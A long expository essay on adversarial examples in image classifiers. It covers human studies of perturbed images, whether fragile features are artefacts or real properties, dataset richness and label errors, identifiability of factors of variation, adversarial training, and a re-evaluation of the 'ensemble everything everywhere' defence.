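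The researchers designed each perturbation to fool ten CNNs at once, because perturbations that fool several networks are more likely to transfer to others. They also put a blurring layer in front of each network to imitate how the eye sees less detail away from the centre of gaze. They changed each colour value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, four times the common limit. People could see the perturbations, but with enough time they could generally still name what the photograph showed.

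A perturbation might cause mistakes just by making a picture messier. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped versions changed other networks' answers for fewer than 1.5% of images, compared with 57% to 89% for the unflipped ones. People also made more mistakes with the unflipped versions, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), according to Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. The averages differed by about two thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66).

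In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, a participant might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of classes, people chose the class the image was perturbed towards significantly more than half the time. Lower image quality alone would not explain this preference.

Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which need time to act, may correct the first impression. They also say people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to images that attacks on these networks don't find. In a later test without a time limit, 50 people confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of the pictures with real perturbations and 8.9% of those with flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues caution that some of the original effect may therefore come from perturbations covering parts of the animal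 that people need to see.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used a different task with no time limit. Many of their images were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently classifies as familiar objects. AlexNet, for example, classified a golden blob as a bagel. The researchers told participants that a machine had named each image and asked them to guess the name. They recruited 200 people online for most of their eight experiments and 400 for one.

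When people chose between AlexNet's label and a random one, they picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. In a harder version with 48 labels, the researchers reported that 88% of participants agreed with the machine at above-chance rates. The result was similar when the researchers asked participants, "What is this?"

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that the 88% is easy to misread. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels for each of 48 images will match the machine on one image on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with at least two matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. If participants guessed at random, 26% would get two or more matches and 37% would get exactly one, so about 45% would count as agreeing. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the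 machine on half the images.

Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average share of images on which people and the network agreed. These averages are hard to compare, because some tasks had two possible answers and others had many. A rough correction is

$$k=\frac{a-c}{1-c},$$

where $a$ is the observed agreement and $c$ is the agreement expected from guessing. If people either saw the machine's answer in an image or guessed at random, $k$ would be the share of images in which they saw it. The last column applies this correction to the averages:

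| Images | Possible answers | Chance | Agreement | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 48% |
| Fooling patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 23% |
| Fooling patterns | 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% | 8% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 images | 12.5% | 29.0% | 19% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 digits | 11.1% | 16.0% | 6% |
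| Photographs with a noisy patch | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 73.5% | 47% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 59.6% | 19% |

People can also beat chance by eliminating answers. If a pattern contains a bright orange curve, "volcano" is a better guess than "penguin", even to someone who doesn't see a volcano. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the fooling patterns, which the network had labelled with more than 99% confidence when choosing from 1,000 labels. People chose from four labels for each pattern. When the alternatives were random, they picked the network's label 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the alternatives shared visible features with the image, such as "table lamp", "lighter" and "missile" for the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%. After the correction for guessing, agreement fell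 from 33% to 5%.

The results also depended on the choice of images. For each of ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues took the fooling image that people had rated least like the class. People matched these images to the network's labels less often than chance, although the network was as confident about them as about the versions that looked more like the class. In another test, the researchers made static-like images by adjusting random pixels until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident. People agreed with the networks' labels at chance level, and their agreement was not significantly better for any single image. People did better with the static images that Zhou and Firestone used, which were made by a different method. Many of those had a faint object near the centre, which may explain the difference.

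Attacks that transfer between networks do not always transfer to people. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 patterns that at least nine of ten networks placed in the same class. When the alternative labels were well chosen, people picked the networks' label slightly less often than chance. They agreed with one another more than with the networks.

### Faint changes and unlimited time

Unlike fooling patterns, the original puzzle involves photographs that look unchanged. Veerabadran and colleagues tested such photographs, using perturbations of only 2 to 16 steps and no time limit. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named class. Both versions had the same visible content, so it could not determine the choice, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

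In one experiment, the researchers perturbed the two versions towards different classes. For example, both might show an omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers sometimes asked which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. Someone who preferred the sharper picture would choose the same one both times and be right only half the time. On average, people chose the image that the networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance (95% confidence interval).

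Even perturbations of two steps had a reliable effect, with a Cohen's d of 0.18. People chose the predicted image 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Corrected for guessing, these rates are 4% and 71%.

The researchers also checked whether the images that influenced this kind of network most were the ones that influenced people most, which is close to the image-by-image comparison that Wichmann and Geirhos recommend. The rank correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.29 across the three experiments, so a network's response to an image only weakly predicts how people will respond to it.

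### What agreement above chance can show

A shared cue is enough to produce agreement above chance, so the agreement is weak evidence of a shared concept. Zhou and Firestone give the example of a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. Similarly, someone who picks the more cat-like omelette doesn't think it is a cat. Neither a person making a forced choice nor a classifier with a fixed list of labels can express this difference.

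The results also don't show that people perceive the same features the network uses. Goh measured leakage and found that attacks on CIFAR-10 images push robust features slightly towards the target class. A perturbation might therefore both make some edges slightly more cat-like and add an invisible pattern that has most of the effect on the network. If people responded only to the edges, their answers would still be biased towards "cat".

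Veerabadran and colleagues report some evidence for this possibility. People preferred perturbations made with vision transformers to those made with CNNs, and the transformers' perturbations followed the edges in the photographs more closely. Across individual pairs, people also tended to choose the image whose perturbation contained more edges, but the correlation was only 0.16. The researchers conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Even if they are right, people may not respond to the particular patterns that change a network's answer.

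The experiments are evidence against a complete separation between human and machine perception. The researchers optimised the perturbations only to change networks' answers, yet human choices moved in the predicted direction. If the perturbations had been meaningless noise to people, asking about trucks instead of cats would not have changed which omelette image they chose.

People's failure to see a perturbation may also be unrelated to their concepts. Zhou and Firestone note that some versions of the best-known example, a panda that a network classified as a gibbon, involve changes too small to alter any pixel on an ordinary screen. Nobody could see such changes, whatever their concept of a panda. Dujmović and colleagues answer that eyesight can't be the main difference between people and networks, because networks also make mistakes when someone recolours an object or turns it to an unusual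 angle, and people can see those changes.

A better reason to doubt that the network has the concept is that it can give the faint cue enough weight to change its answer, even though a whole animal is still plainly visible. People made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them simply to classify single perturbed photographs, even with changes of 16 steps.

### Signal, noise and artefacts

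Some fragile features may predict the labels. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that researchers have too often treated such features as either random noise or real properties of the objects. He adds a third possibility, that some are artefacts, which can be predictive but arise from the way a system processes its input.

A lens flare, for example, shows where a light source is and how bright it is, but the bright shapes in the photograph exist only because of the lens. A mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon, which occurs when a sum of smooth waves approximates a sudden jump. If the signal jumps from −1 to 1, the sum overshoots to about 1.18. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't remove it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but gives the wrong value for the signal.

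Buckner also describes cycling through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine. The jagged pattern he saw perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a property of the forest, since medicine that removed the pattern would not have changed the trees.

He allows that some features people miss are not artefacts. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see striking patterns in plumage that looks dull to people. These patterns are real and may determine which birds mate. So the fact that people can't see a feature doesn't settle whether it belongs to the object or comes from the processing. Whether a feature counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose of the investigation, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately.

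The problem resembles the choice between the cow rule and the grass rule. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" as green before a certain time and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that time fits both "green" and "grue", so the observations don't explain why people expect later emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution shaped people to notice similarities that were useful to their ancestors. Buckner points out that other similarities may also be useful, and that networks might detect some of them.

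He proposes three ways to separate useful features from misleading ones:

- **Classifying features by origin.** Researchers would work out which choices of architecture and training produce each type. Crawford and colleagues have since begun to separate non-robust features from bugs.
- **Comparing methods.** A feature is less likely to be an artefact if very different methods find it.
- **Testing interventions.** Researchers would check whether changing the feature also changes the thing they want to predict or control.

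Existing results on the second test are mixed. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, which suggests that some fragile features depend on training with labels. Human vision is learned by yet another method, so the small bias that Veerabadran and colleagues measured suggests that something in the perturbations is not peculiar to networks, though that bias may come from robust features. The third test can be too strict for classification, because the colour of a cow's coat is a legitimate clue to its species even though repainting the cow wouldn't change its species.

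### Human and non-human concepts

According to Freiesleben, someone who has a concept can sort things that fall under it from things that don't, and can use it in certain tasks. Both abilities come in degrees. For example, a child may have learned to add positive numbers but not negative ones. He calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it.

On this definition, something can become a human concept over time, as "smartphone" has in the last hundred years. If people learned to detect one of a network's hidden textures with an instrument, named it and used the name in conversation, the texture would become a human concept without any change to the network.

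As evidence that networks learn some human concepts, Freiesleben cites tests with concept activation vectors. Researchers collect images that contain something, such as the colour red, and images that don't. They find the direction in the network's internal activity that best separates the two groups, then check whether moving the activity along it changes the prediction. Such tests suggest that image classifiers use red to identify fire engines.

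The examples researchers use in this method can fit more than one concept, just as a training set can. If the only orange objects in their images are basketballs, the direction they find for "basketball" may really stand for "orange". They also have to supply examples of whatever they are looking for, so the method can't reveal a concept that no person has. Freiesleben speculates that there are probably more predictive concepts that people don't use than ones they do, but nobody has a way to count them.

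### A texture that never fails

A hypothetical case shows where these positions differ. Suppose every finch of a certain species has a fine texture in its plumage, no other animal has it, and people can't see it. A classifier gives the species' name exactly when it detects the texture. Suppose too that another species looks identical to people. The table compares the classifier's answers with two ways of fixing the concept, one based on biology and the other on how the animal looks to people:

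| Photograph | In the species, according to biology? | In the category, judged by appearance? | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal finch of the species | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A finch of the look-alike species | No | Yes | No |
| A finch of the species with the texture edited out | Yes | Yes | No |
| A dog with the texture edited in | No | No | Yes |

If biology defines the concept, for instance by common descent, the classifier identifies real finches better than people do. The texture is still only a sign of the species. A finch born without it because of a mutation would still belong to its parents' species, but the classifier would reject it.

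Birdwatchers also rely on signs, and nobody says they therefore lack the concept. But a birdwatcher can learn that a sign has failed and accept other evidence, such as the bird's parentage or DNA, while the classifier has only the texture. By Freiesleben's standard, the classifier has the concept only to a limited degree, because it can do little with the concept beyond sorting natural examples perfectly.

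Buckner's distinction between real features and artefacts applies here too. If the finches can see the texture and use it to choose mates, it is a real feature that helps keep the species separate. But a similar pattern might appear in the photographs only because of how a camera's compression software processes this plumage. It would then be an artefact, and the classifier would fail on photographs from a different camera. Photographs from one type of camera might not be enough to tell which explanation is right.

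If people's judgement of appearance defines the concept, the classifier does worse, because it separates two kinds of finch that people place in one category. Even without the look-alike species, it would be wrong about the edited photographs. The texture is therefore a shortcut, even if it never fails on a natural photograph. However, the labellers might say that they mean whatever ornithologists mean by the name. In that case biology defines the concept, and the classifier is right about the look-alikes.

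Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a human phenomenon because people decide which changes count as small. The finch case limits what this implies, because a classifier that rejects the finch without its texture is wrong by the biological standard as well as the human one. Someone might object that an edited photograph has no correct label because it no longer shows a real animal, but the texture could instead be hidden by dyeing a live finch, which doesn't change its species.

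ImageNet mixes two standards. A dog's breed is partly a matter of ancestry, but the workers who approved the photographs judged by sight. A network that detected a perfectly reliable sign of whippet ancestry, invisible to people, could therefore identify the breed correctly while departing from the workers' judgements.

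## What a dataset must contain to single out the intended concept

Photographs can single out the labellers' concept only if some of them show cases that would be labelled differently under rival concepts, such as a cow in a barn. This is true whether labellers go by biology or by appearance. A dataset's chance of containing such a photograph depends on its size and on how common these cases are where its photographs come from.

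### The chance of a separating image

Suppose a rival rule disagrees with the intended concept on a fraction $q$ of the images from the source. A separating image is one on which they disagree. Each image has a probability of $1-q$ of not separating the two rules, so the chance that $n$ independent images all fail to do so is

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn}.$$

If the rules disagree on one image in 10,000, a dataset of 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, would contain five images that separate them on average, with a 0.7% chance of containing none. ImageNet's training set, with 1.28 million images, would contain about 128 on average.

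A training set is much less likely to reveal a mistake confined to one class. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class. If a rule for whippets fails on one whippet photograph in 10,000 and on nothing else, there is an 88% chance that the training set contains no photograph that reveals the mistake.

The formula also assumes that the images are independent, and many are not. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that 34 of the 50 validation images of "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires. Those 34 images provide little more information about planetariums than one or two would.

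If $q$ is zero, the chance of no separation is 1 for every $n$. This happens when two rules differ only on images that no camera would produce, such as a frog photograph with a computed pixel perturbation. A rule that uses only fragile features isn't quite such a case, because those features sometimes indicate the wrong class in ordinary photographs too. But a network can combine them with more reliable features into a rule that is right on almost every natural photograph and wrong under attack. More photographs would do almost nothing to correct that rule.

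### Separating images among wrong labels

A separating image also needs the right label, and 128 is small compared with the number of labelling errors in ImageNet. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag 5,440 suspicious labels among the 50,000 validation images, then showed each flagged image to five workers. For 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the validation set, fewer than three workers accepted the label. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the whole validation set with help from models, and concluded that about 12% of the original labels are wrong.

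If the training set has similar error rates, it contains between 75,000 and 154,000 wrong labels. Even the rate that ImageNet's makers found, five errors in 1,500 images, would mean about 4,300.

Random label errors would not favour the shortcut, since they would count against both rules equally, but they can add far more to the loss than the 128 separating images do. Suppose a network follows the shortcut and gives the recorded label a probability of 0.01 on each separating image and on each of 75,000 mislabelled ones. The separating images then add about 0.0005 to the average loss, and the mislabelled ones add 0.27. The network can reduce both amounts by memorising individual images, as Nakkiran's network did when it fitted wrong labels. Memorising the 128 separating images as exceptions to the shortcut lowers the training loss as much as learning the concept would.

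Automatic cleaning could remove images that show an object without its usual background. *Confident Learning* (2019) describes a method that uses a trained model's predictions to find suspicious labels in ImageNet's training set, so that engineers can delete those images before retraining. If the model relies on grass to recognize cows, the method would also flag a correctly labeled photograph of a cow in a barn.

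Some of a network's failures are on hard images, and others come from wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that at least 36% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a test set built from images that models got wrong. In ImageNet-A, another test set of difficult photographs, two automated judges agreed that the label was wrong for only 4% of the sampled images. Someone has to look at the images to tell which kind of failure each one is.

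Systematic errors do more harm because a network can learn the wrong rule from them. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on the training images labelled "tiger cat", a class meant for striped domestic cats. It classified 23.8% of them as tigers. They take this as an estimate of the true share, which would mean about 300 tigers in the class. These are separating images, but their labels support "any striped cat, however large" over the intended concept, and more images from the same source would add evidence for the wrong rule.

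Larger networks seem to learn such regularities more thoroughly. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on the mislabelled validation images that workers could correct, larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller ones did, but the corrected labels less often.

People disagree about the right label for some images. Kisel and colleagues compared several earlier studies that had relabelled parts of the validation set. About 57% of the images had been checked by more than one study, but only 33% of the full set had the same labels in every study that checked them. Volkov and colleagues had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but they had to keep revising class names and definitions as annotators came across new cases. If a concept doesn't determine how to label a case, a photograph of that case can't distinguish the concept from another rule.

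### Five kinds of richness

"Richer" can mean at least five things, which affect the separation of rules in different ways:

| Kind of richness | Example for cows | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | A million more photographs from the same search engines | Gives more chances to include a rare separating image |
| Variety of settings | Cows in barns, in snow and on beaches | Makes separating images more common for many rival rules at once |
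| Counterexamples | Equal numbers of cows on and off grass | Makes separating images common for one known shortcut |
| Breadth of tasks | Labels for breed, pose and body parts as well as "cow" | Adds questions that the shortcut cannot answer |
| Other channels | Captions, video, depth, or the results of moving something | Shows which properties can change separately |

Counterexamples are the most efficient remedy for a known shortcut. The repainted ImageNet photographs and the balanced set of Waterbirds both supplied them. Adding variety doesn't require anyone to know the shortcut, but 1,000 objects, 1,000 backgrounds, 100 viewpoints and 10 kinds of lighting make a billion combinations, and ImageNet has one training photograph for every 780 of them.

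In *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* (The Gradient, 2019), Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu argue that this growth leaves every dataset too small to represent the real world. They cite a case in which someone pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in a jungle, and a network then mistook the monkey for a human and the guitar for a bird. A sofa detector's average precision ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 as the viewpoint changed. They expect fewer problems with medical scans because an organ's surroundings hardly vary.

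Yuille and Liu argue that no dataset can cover every combination, but a dataset may not need to. Cows on a few dozen backgrounds could be enough to make grass a poor clue that an image shows a cow, provided the learner doesn't memorise the backgrounds. Yuille and Liu would also change the learner so that it learns parts and how they combine, and can then recognise combinations it has never seen.

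### How many images robustness takes

There is also a purely statistical reason why a network might need more images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a model with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, in which each image consists of $d$ numbers:

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\theta,\ \sigma^2 I),\qquad \lVert\theta\rVert_2=\sqrt d,\qquad \sigma\le c\,d^{1/4}.$$

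The learner has to estimate $\theta$, the average image of the positive class. One labelled image is enough to bring the ordinary error down to 1% with high probability. If an attacker can shift each of an image's $d$ numbers by up to $\varepsilon$, a number of labelled images proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is enough to reach the same error. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ images, no algorithm does noticeably better than guessing against this attacker.

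A simple example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose each image consists of 10,000 measurements, each averaging $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, with a standard deviation of 5. A learner with one labelled image can use that image's measurements as its weights. Because of noise, about 42% of the weights have the wrong sign, but their errors mostly cancel out on a new image, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

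An attacker who shifts every measurement by 0.5, a tenth of its standard deviation, exploits all the weights at once, including the wrong ones, and accuracy falls almost to zero. Under the same attack, accuracy is about 29% when the weights are averaged over four images and above 99.9% when they are averaged over 25.

The best rule here is both accurate and robust. The learner is vulnerable only because it has too few images to estimate that rule well, not because it relies on a shortcut. The result also assumes that the learner has no prior information about $\theta$.

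Schmidt and colleagues found signs of the same problem in real networks. A network trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images could fit the training set even under attack, but its accuracy on test images fell from 87% without an attack to 47% under attack. On a dataset of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy without an attack stopped improving with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did.

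*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proves that the extra images in this model need no labels. In the example above, the classifier built from one labelled image can label 24 more almost perfectly, and averaging all 25 gives a robust classifier.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images from the large collection that CIFAR-10 itself came from. An ordinary network supplied the missing labels. Robust training then penalised a new network for changing its answer when someone perturbed an image, while ordinary training did not:

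| Training images | Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 labelled | Robust | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| 50,000 labelled and 500,000 unlabelled | Robust | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| 50,000 labelled and 500,000 unlabelled | Ordinary | 96.4% | 0% |

Training on eleven times as many photographs gave no robustness at all when it didn't involve perturbations. We would expect this if natural images almost never separate the fragile rule from the robust one. In the simple Gaussian model, more images were enough for robustness even with ordinary averaging, so that model misses part of what makes real networks vulnerable.

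The labels made little difference. On the house numbers, replacing the network's guesses with true labels for the 531,000 extra images improved accuracy by at most one percentage point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images did.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) explains this by splitting the robust error into two parts, which measure whether the network's answer stays the same under perturbation and whether it is correct on the original image. Only the second requires labels. But stability alone doesn't favour the intended concept, since a network that calls every large green area a cow could also be stable.

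### What unlabelled images leave open

If labels are so often unnecessary, could a network find the right categories by itself in a large enough collection of images? Researchers have studied a version of this question about factors of variation, the separate properties, such as size, position and brightness, that together determine an image. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that a learner cannot identify these factors from unlabelled images unless it starts with suitable assumptions.

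Suppose an object's size $a$ and brightness $b$ vary independently, each following a standard normal distribution. Now define two mixtures of them:

$$u=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

The mixtures are also independent and standard normal, and anyone who knows $u$ and $v$ can calculate $a$ and $b$. A network that describes every image by $u$ and $v$ therefore accounts for the whole collection just as well as one that uses size and brightness. By the theorem, infinitely many such mixtures exist whenever there are two or more independent factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not help.

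The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random starting point and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and there seemed to be no way to tell without labels which models had separated the factors well. They add that real images may have structure that a learner with the right built-in biases could use, so the theorem doesn't rule out success in practice.

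A learner can use pairs of related images to tell which description is intended. If an object's brightness increases by 1 between two images while its size stays the same, $u$ increases by 0.71 and $v$ decreases by 0.71. A learner that knows that only one factor has changed can reject the description in terms of $u$ and $v$, because both values changed.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proves this formally. The learner has to know how many factors differ between the two images, but need not know which ones. With unlimited pairs, it can then recover each factor separately, although not the factors' names or scales. Two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm make a suitable pair, since some joints will have moved and others won't. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) gives another example, a pair of photographs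 showing different people wearing the same glasses. Such photographs are easier to collect than labels for every style of glasses.

The theorem for pairs assumes that the factors are independent, which is false for cows and grass. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) avoids this assumption by using interventions, which set one factor to a fixed value. In its example, an image shows two balls, and the position of one influences the position of the other. The researchers collect images with one coordinate of a ball held fixed, and require one of the network's outputs to stay constant across them. If the other factors vary freely and the image is a polynomial function of the factors, that output must be the fixed coordinate, up to a shift and a change of scale.

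The requirements grow when less is known about how the factors produce the image. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) drops the polynomial assumption but needs two sets of images for every factor, each from a different intervention. A dataset with 100 factors would need 200 controlled experiments. Internet photographs rarely come from such experiments, but a robot or a child can intervene by picking up an object and turning it around.

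Labels can also help to recover the factors if there are enough different ones. A network may need only an image's position along one line to separate two classes, but separating a thousand can require many directions. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proved that ordinary training on labels can recover the underlying factors up to a linear transformation. The proof requires that the classes are numerous and well spread out, that the images of each class scatter evenly around its centre, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss.

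This is good evidence that a broad range of tasks is a kind of richness, but it concerns what a network represents, not which of those representations it uses. Also, a concept such as "cow" is not a factor like size or position, so a network that has separated all the factors still has to learn which combinations of them people call a cow.

### People learn from finite data too

Children learn what a cow is from a limited number of examples, many of them in picture books. If finite data can never exclude every rival rule, people must also rely on built-in preferences, and a network could too.

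A standard calculation shows how much preferences matter. Suppose a learner might adopt any of $M$ wrong rules, each of which disagrees with the concept on at least a fraction $q$ of images. The chance that at least one of them fits $n$ correctly labelled images is at most $M(1-q)^n$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{1}{q}\left(\ln M+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

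With $q = 1/10{,}000$ and $\delta = 1\%$, a learner that considers a million rules needs about 184,000 images. AlexNet has 60 million weights, so even if each could take only two values, there would be $2^{60{,}000{,}000}$ possible rules, and the formula would require about 416 billion images. Real networks learn from far fewer images because the formula allows for the worst case, in which the learner might choose any rule that fits. Training is much more likely to produce some rules than others, and the earlier experiments on digits and vehicles showed that the likelier rules are not always the intended ones.

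Children also learn from rich data, so comparing them with networks weakens the case for richer datasets less than it first appears. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has about 63 million seconds of visual experience by the age of four. Very little of this experience is labeled, but consecutive views are nearly identical, so successive views of the same cow provide the kind of pairs that make factors identifiable. The child can also walk around the cow or touch it. Yuille and Liu cite studies suggesting that infants learn by building causal models of their surroundings. It is still unclear how much of the difference between children and networks comes from this experience and how much comes from evolved preferences.

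The fifth step of the argument therefore needs to mention the learner. A dataset is too poor for a learner if the learner is biased toward a rival rule and the images don't provide enough evidence against it. Richer data will help if it provides that evidence, but changing the learner's bias could have the same effect.

Schmidt and colleagues give a case in which a preference fully replaces data. In their second model, every pixel is either $+1$ or $-1$. A layer that rounds each value to the nearer of the two removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one labelled image is then enough for both ordinary and robust accuracy. A similar layer greatly reduced the number of images that networks needed to classify handwritten digits robustly, since those images are almost entirely black and white. It made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

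## Adversarial training: ruling out fragile features by force

Rounding every pixel to black or white steers a classifier of handwritten digits away from fragile features, but nobody knows an equally simple rule for colour photographs. Adversarial training instead uses examples. The network trains on images that an attack has perturbed to fool it, paired with their original labels. This directly tests whether fragile features are what separates networks from people. If they are, a network that can no longer use them should end up with something close to human concepts.

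### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\,-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\Big]$$

The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the trainer's. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program searches for a good approximation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a typical loop for CIFAR-10:

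1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random perturbation to each.
2. Move every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and trim any total change above 8/255. Do this ten times.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Attack the updated network on the next batch.

Their version also uses the unaltered images, to balance the two kinds of accuracy. Each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

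An early attempt to apply adversarial training to ImageNet showed how easily a network can find a new shortcut. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that adversarially trained networks could do better on perturbed images than on unaltered ones. The attack used the true label to construct each perturbation, so the networks could learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking and found a way to prevent it.

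A linear classifier shows which features adversarial training removes. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, an attacker who can shift each input by $\varepsilon$ can lower the score for the right class by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, where $w_i$ is the weight on input $i$. Suppose the attacker can shift each input by 0.06, and the inputs include the earlier 10,000 weak measurements with mean $0.03y$, whose average was right 99.9% of the time. If every weak measurement has a positive weight $w$, together they add $300w$ to the score for the right class on average, and the attacker subtracts $600w$. Any weight on these measurements therefore lowers the worst-case score, so adversarial training reduces it to zero. The single measurement with mean $y$ adds $w$ on average and loses only $0.06w$, so the classifier keeps it. The two features are equally accurate, but adversarial training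 removes the weak measurements because the signal in each is smaller than $\varepsilon$.

### Both data and a judgement

Adversarial training adds the images that matter most for dataset richness, those that a fragile rule and a robust rule would label differently. Ordinary photographs almost never include such images, which is why Carmon and colleagues got no robustness from eleven times as many images without perturbations. The attack generates them by searching for the perturbed images that the current network gets most wrong.

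However, no person looks at these images. The program copies the label from the original photograph, assuming that people would see the same thing in both. That assumption depends on $\varepsilon$, which people choose by judging which images are alike. AlexNet's designers made a similar judgement when they kept the labels of mirrored and colour-shifted photographs.

Supporters of richer data and supporters of better built-in preferences can therefore both claim adversarial training as their own remedy.

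### What robust networks respond to

Researchers can see what a network responds to by calculating, for every pixel, how a small change would affect the score for a class. For an ordinary network, the pattern mostly looks like static. For many robust networks, it resembles parts of the object. With such a network, repeatedly changing a blank image to raise the score for "cat" produces cat-like features. Ilyas and colleagues relied on the same kind of match between what the network responds to and what people see when they rebuilt images from a robust network's internal activity.

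Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, report that small perturbations designed with robust networks can strongly and precisely change the category people see. Perturbations designed with ordinary networks did not have this effect. The researchers call the successful perturbations wormholes because they are short routes through image space from one category to a very different one. They leave open whether every image has one.

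This effect differs in kind from the small bias that Veerabadran and colleagues measured, where people still recognised the original object. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, people may fail to recover the right category from such images even with extra time. The perturbations must therefore change something that people use to recognise objects, which is good evidence that adversarial training makes a network's features more like human ones. But a network and a person can share many features and still draw category boundaries in different places.

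### A defence with human-looking gradients

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed "ensemble everything everywhere", a method meant to produce robust networks without adversarial training. The network receives copies of an image at several resolutions, each with added noise. Classifiers attached to several of its layers vote on the answer, with a rule that limits the influence of any single overconfident vote. It should be hard for a perturbation to fool many layers at many resolutions at once.

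With this approach, the gradients resembled objects and the networks did well against AutoAttack. But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the method mainly made adversarial examples harder for a standard attack to find. They trained networks with the released code and tested them on 100 images with changes of up to 8/255. Under a stronger evaluation, robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

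An earlier version of the re-evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations far above the limit. Fort discovered the bug, and these are the corrected figures. They do not cover the larger networks in the original paper, some of which also used adversarial training, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released those networks.

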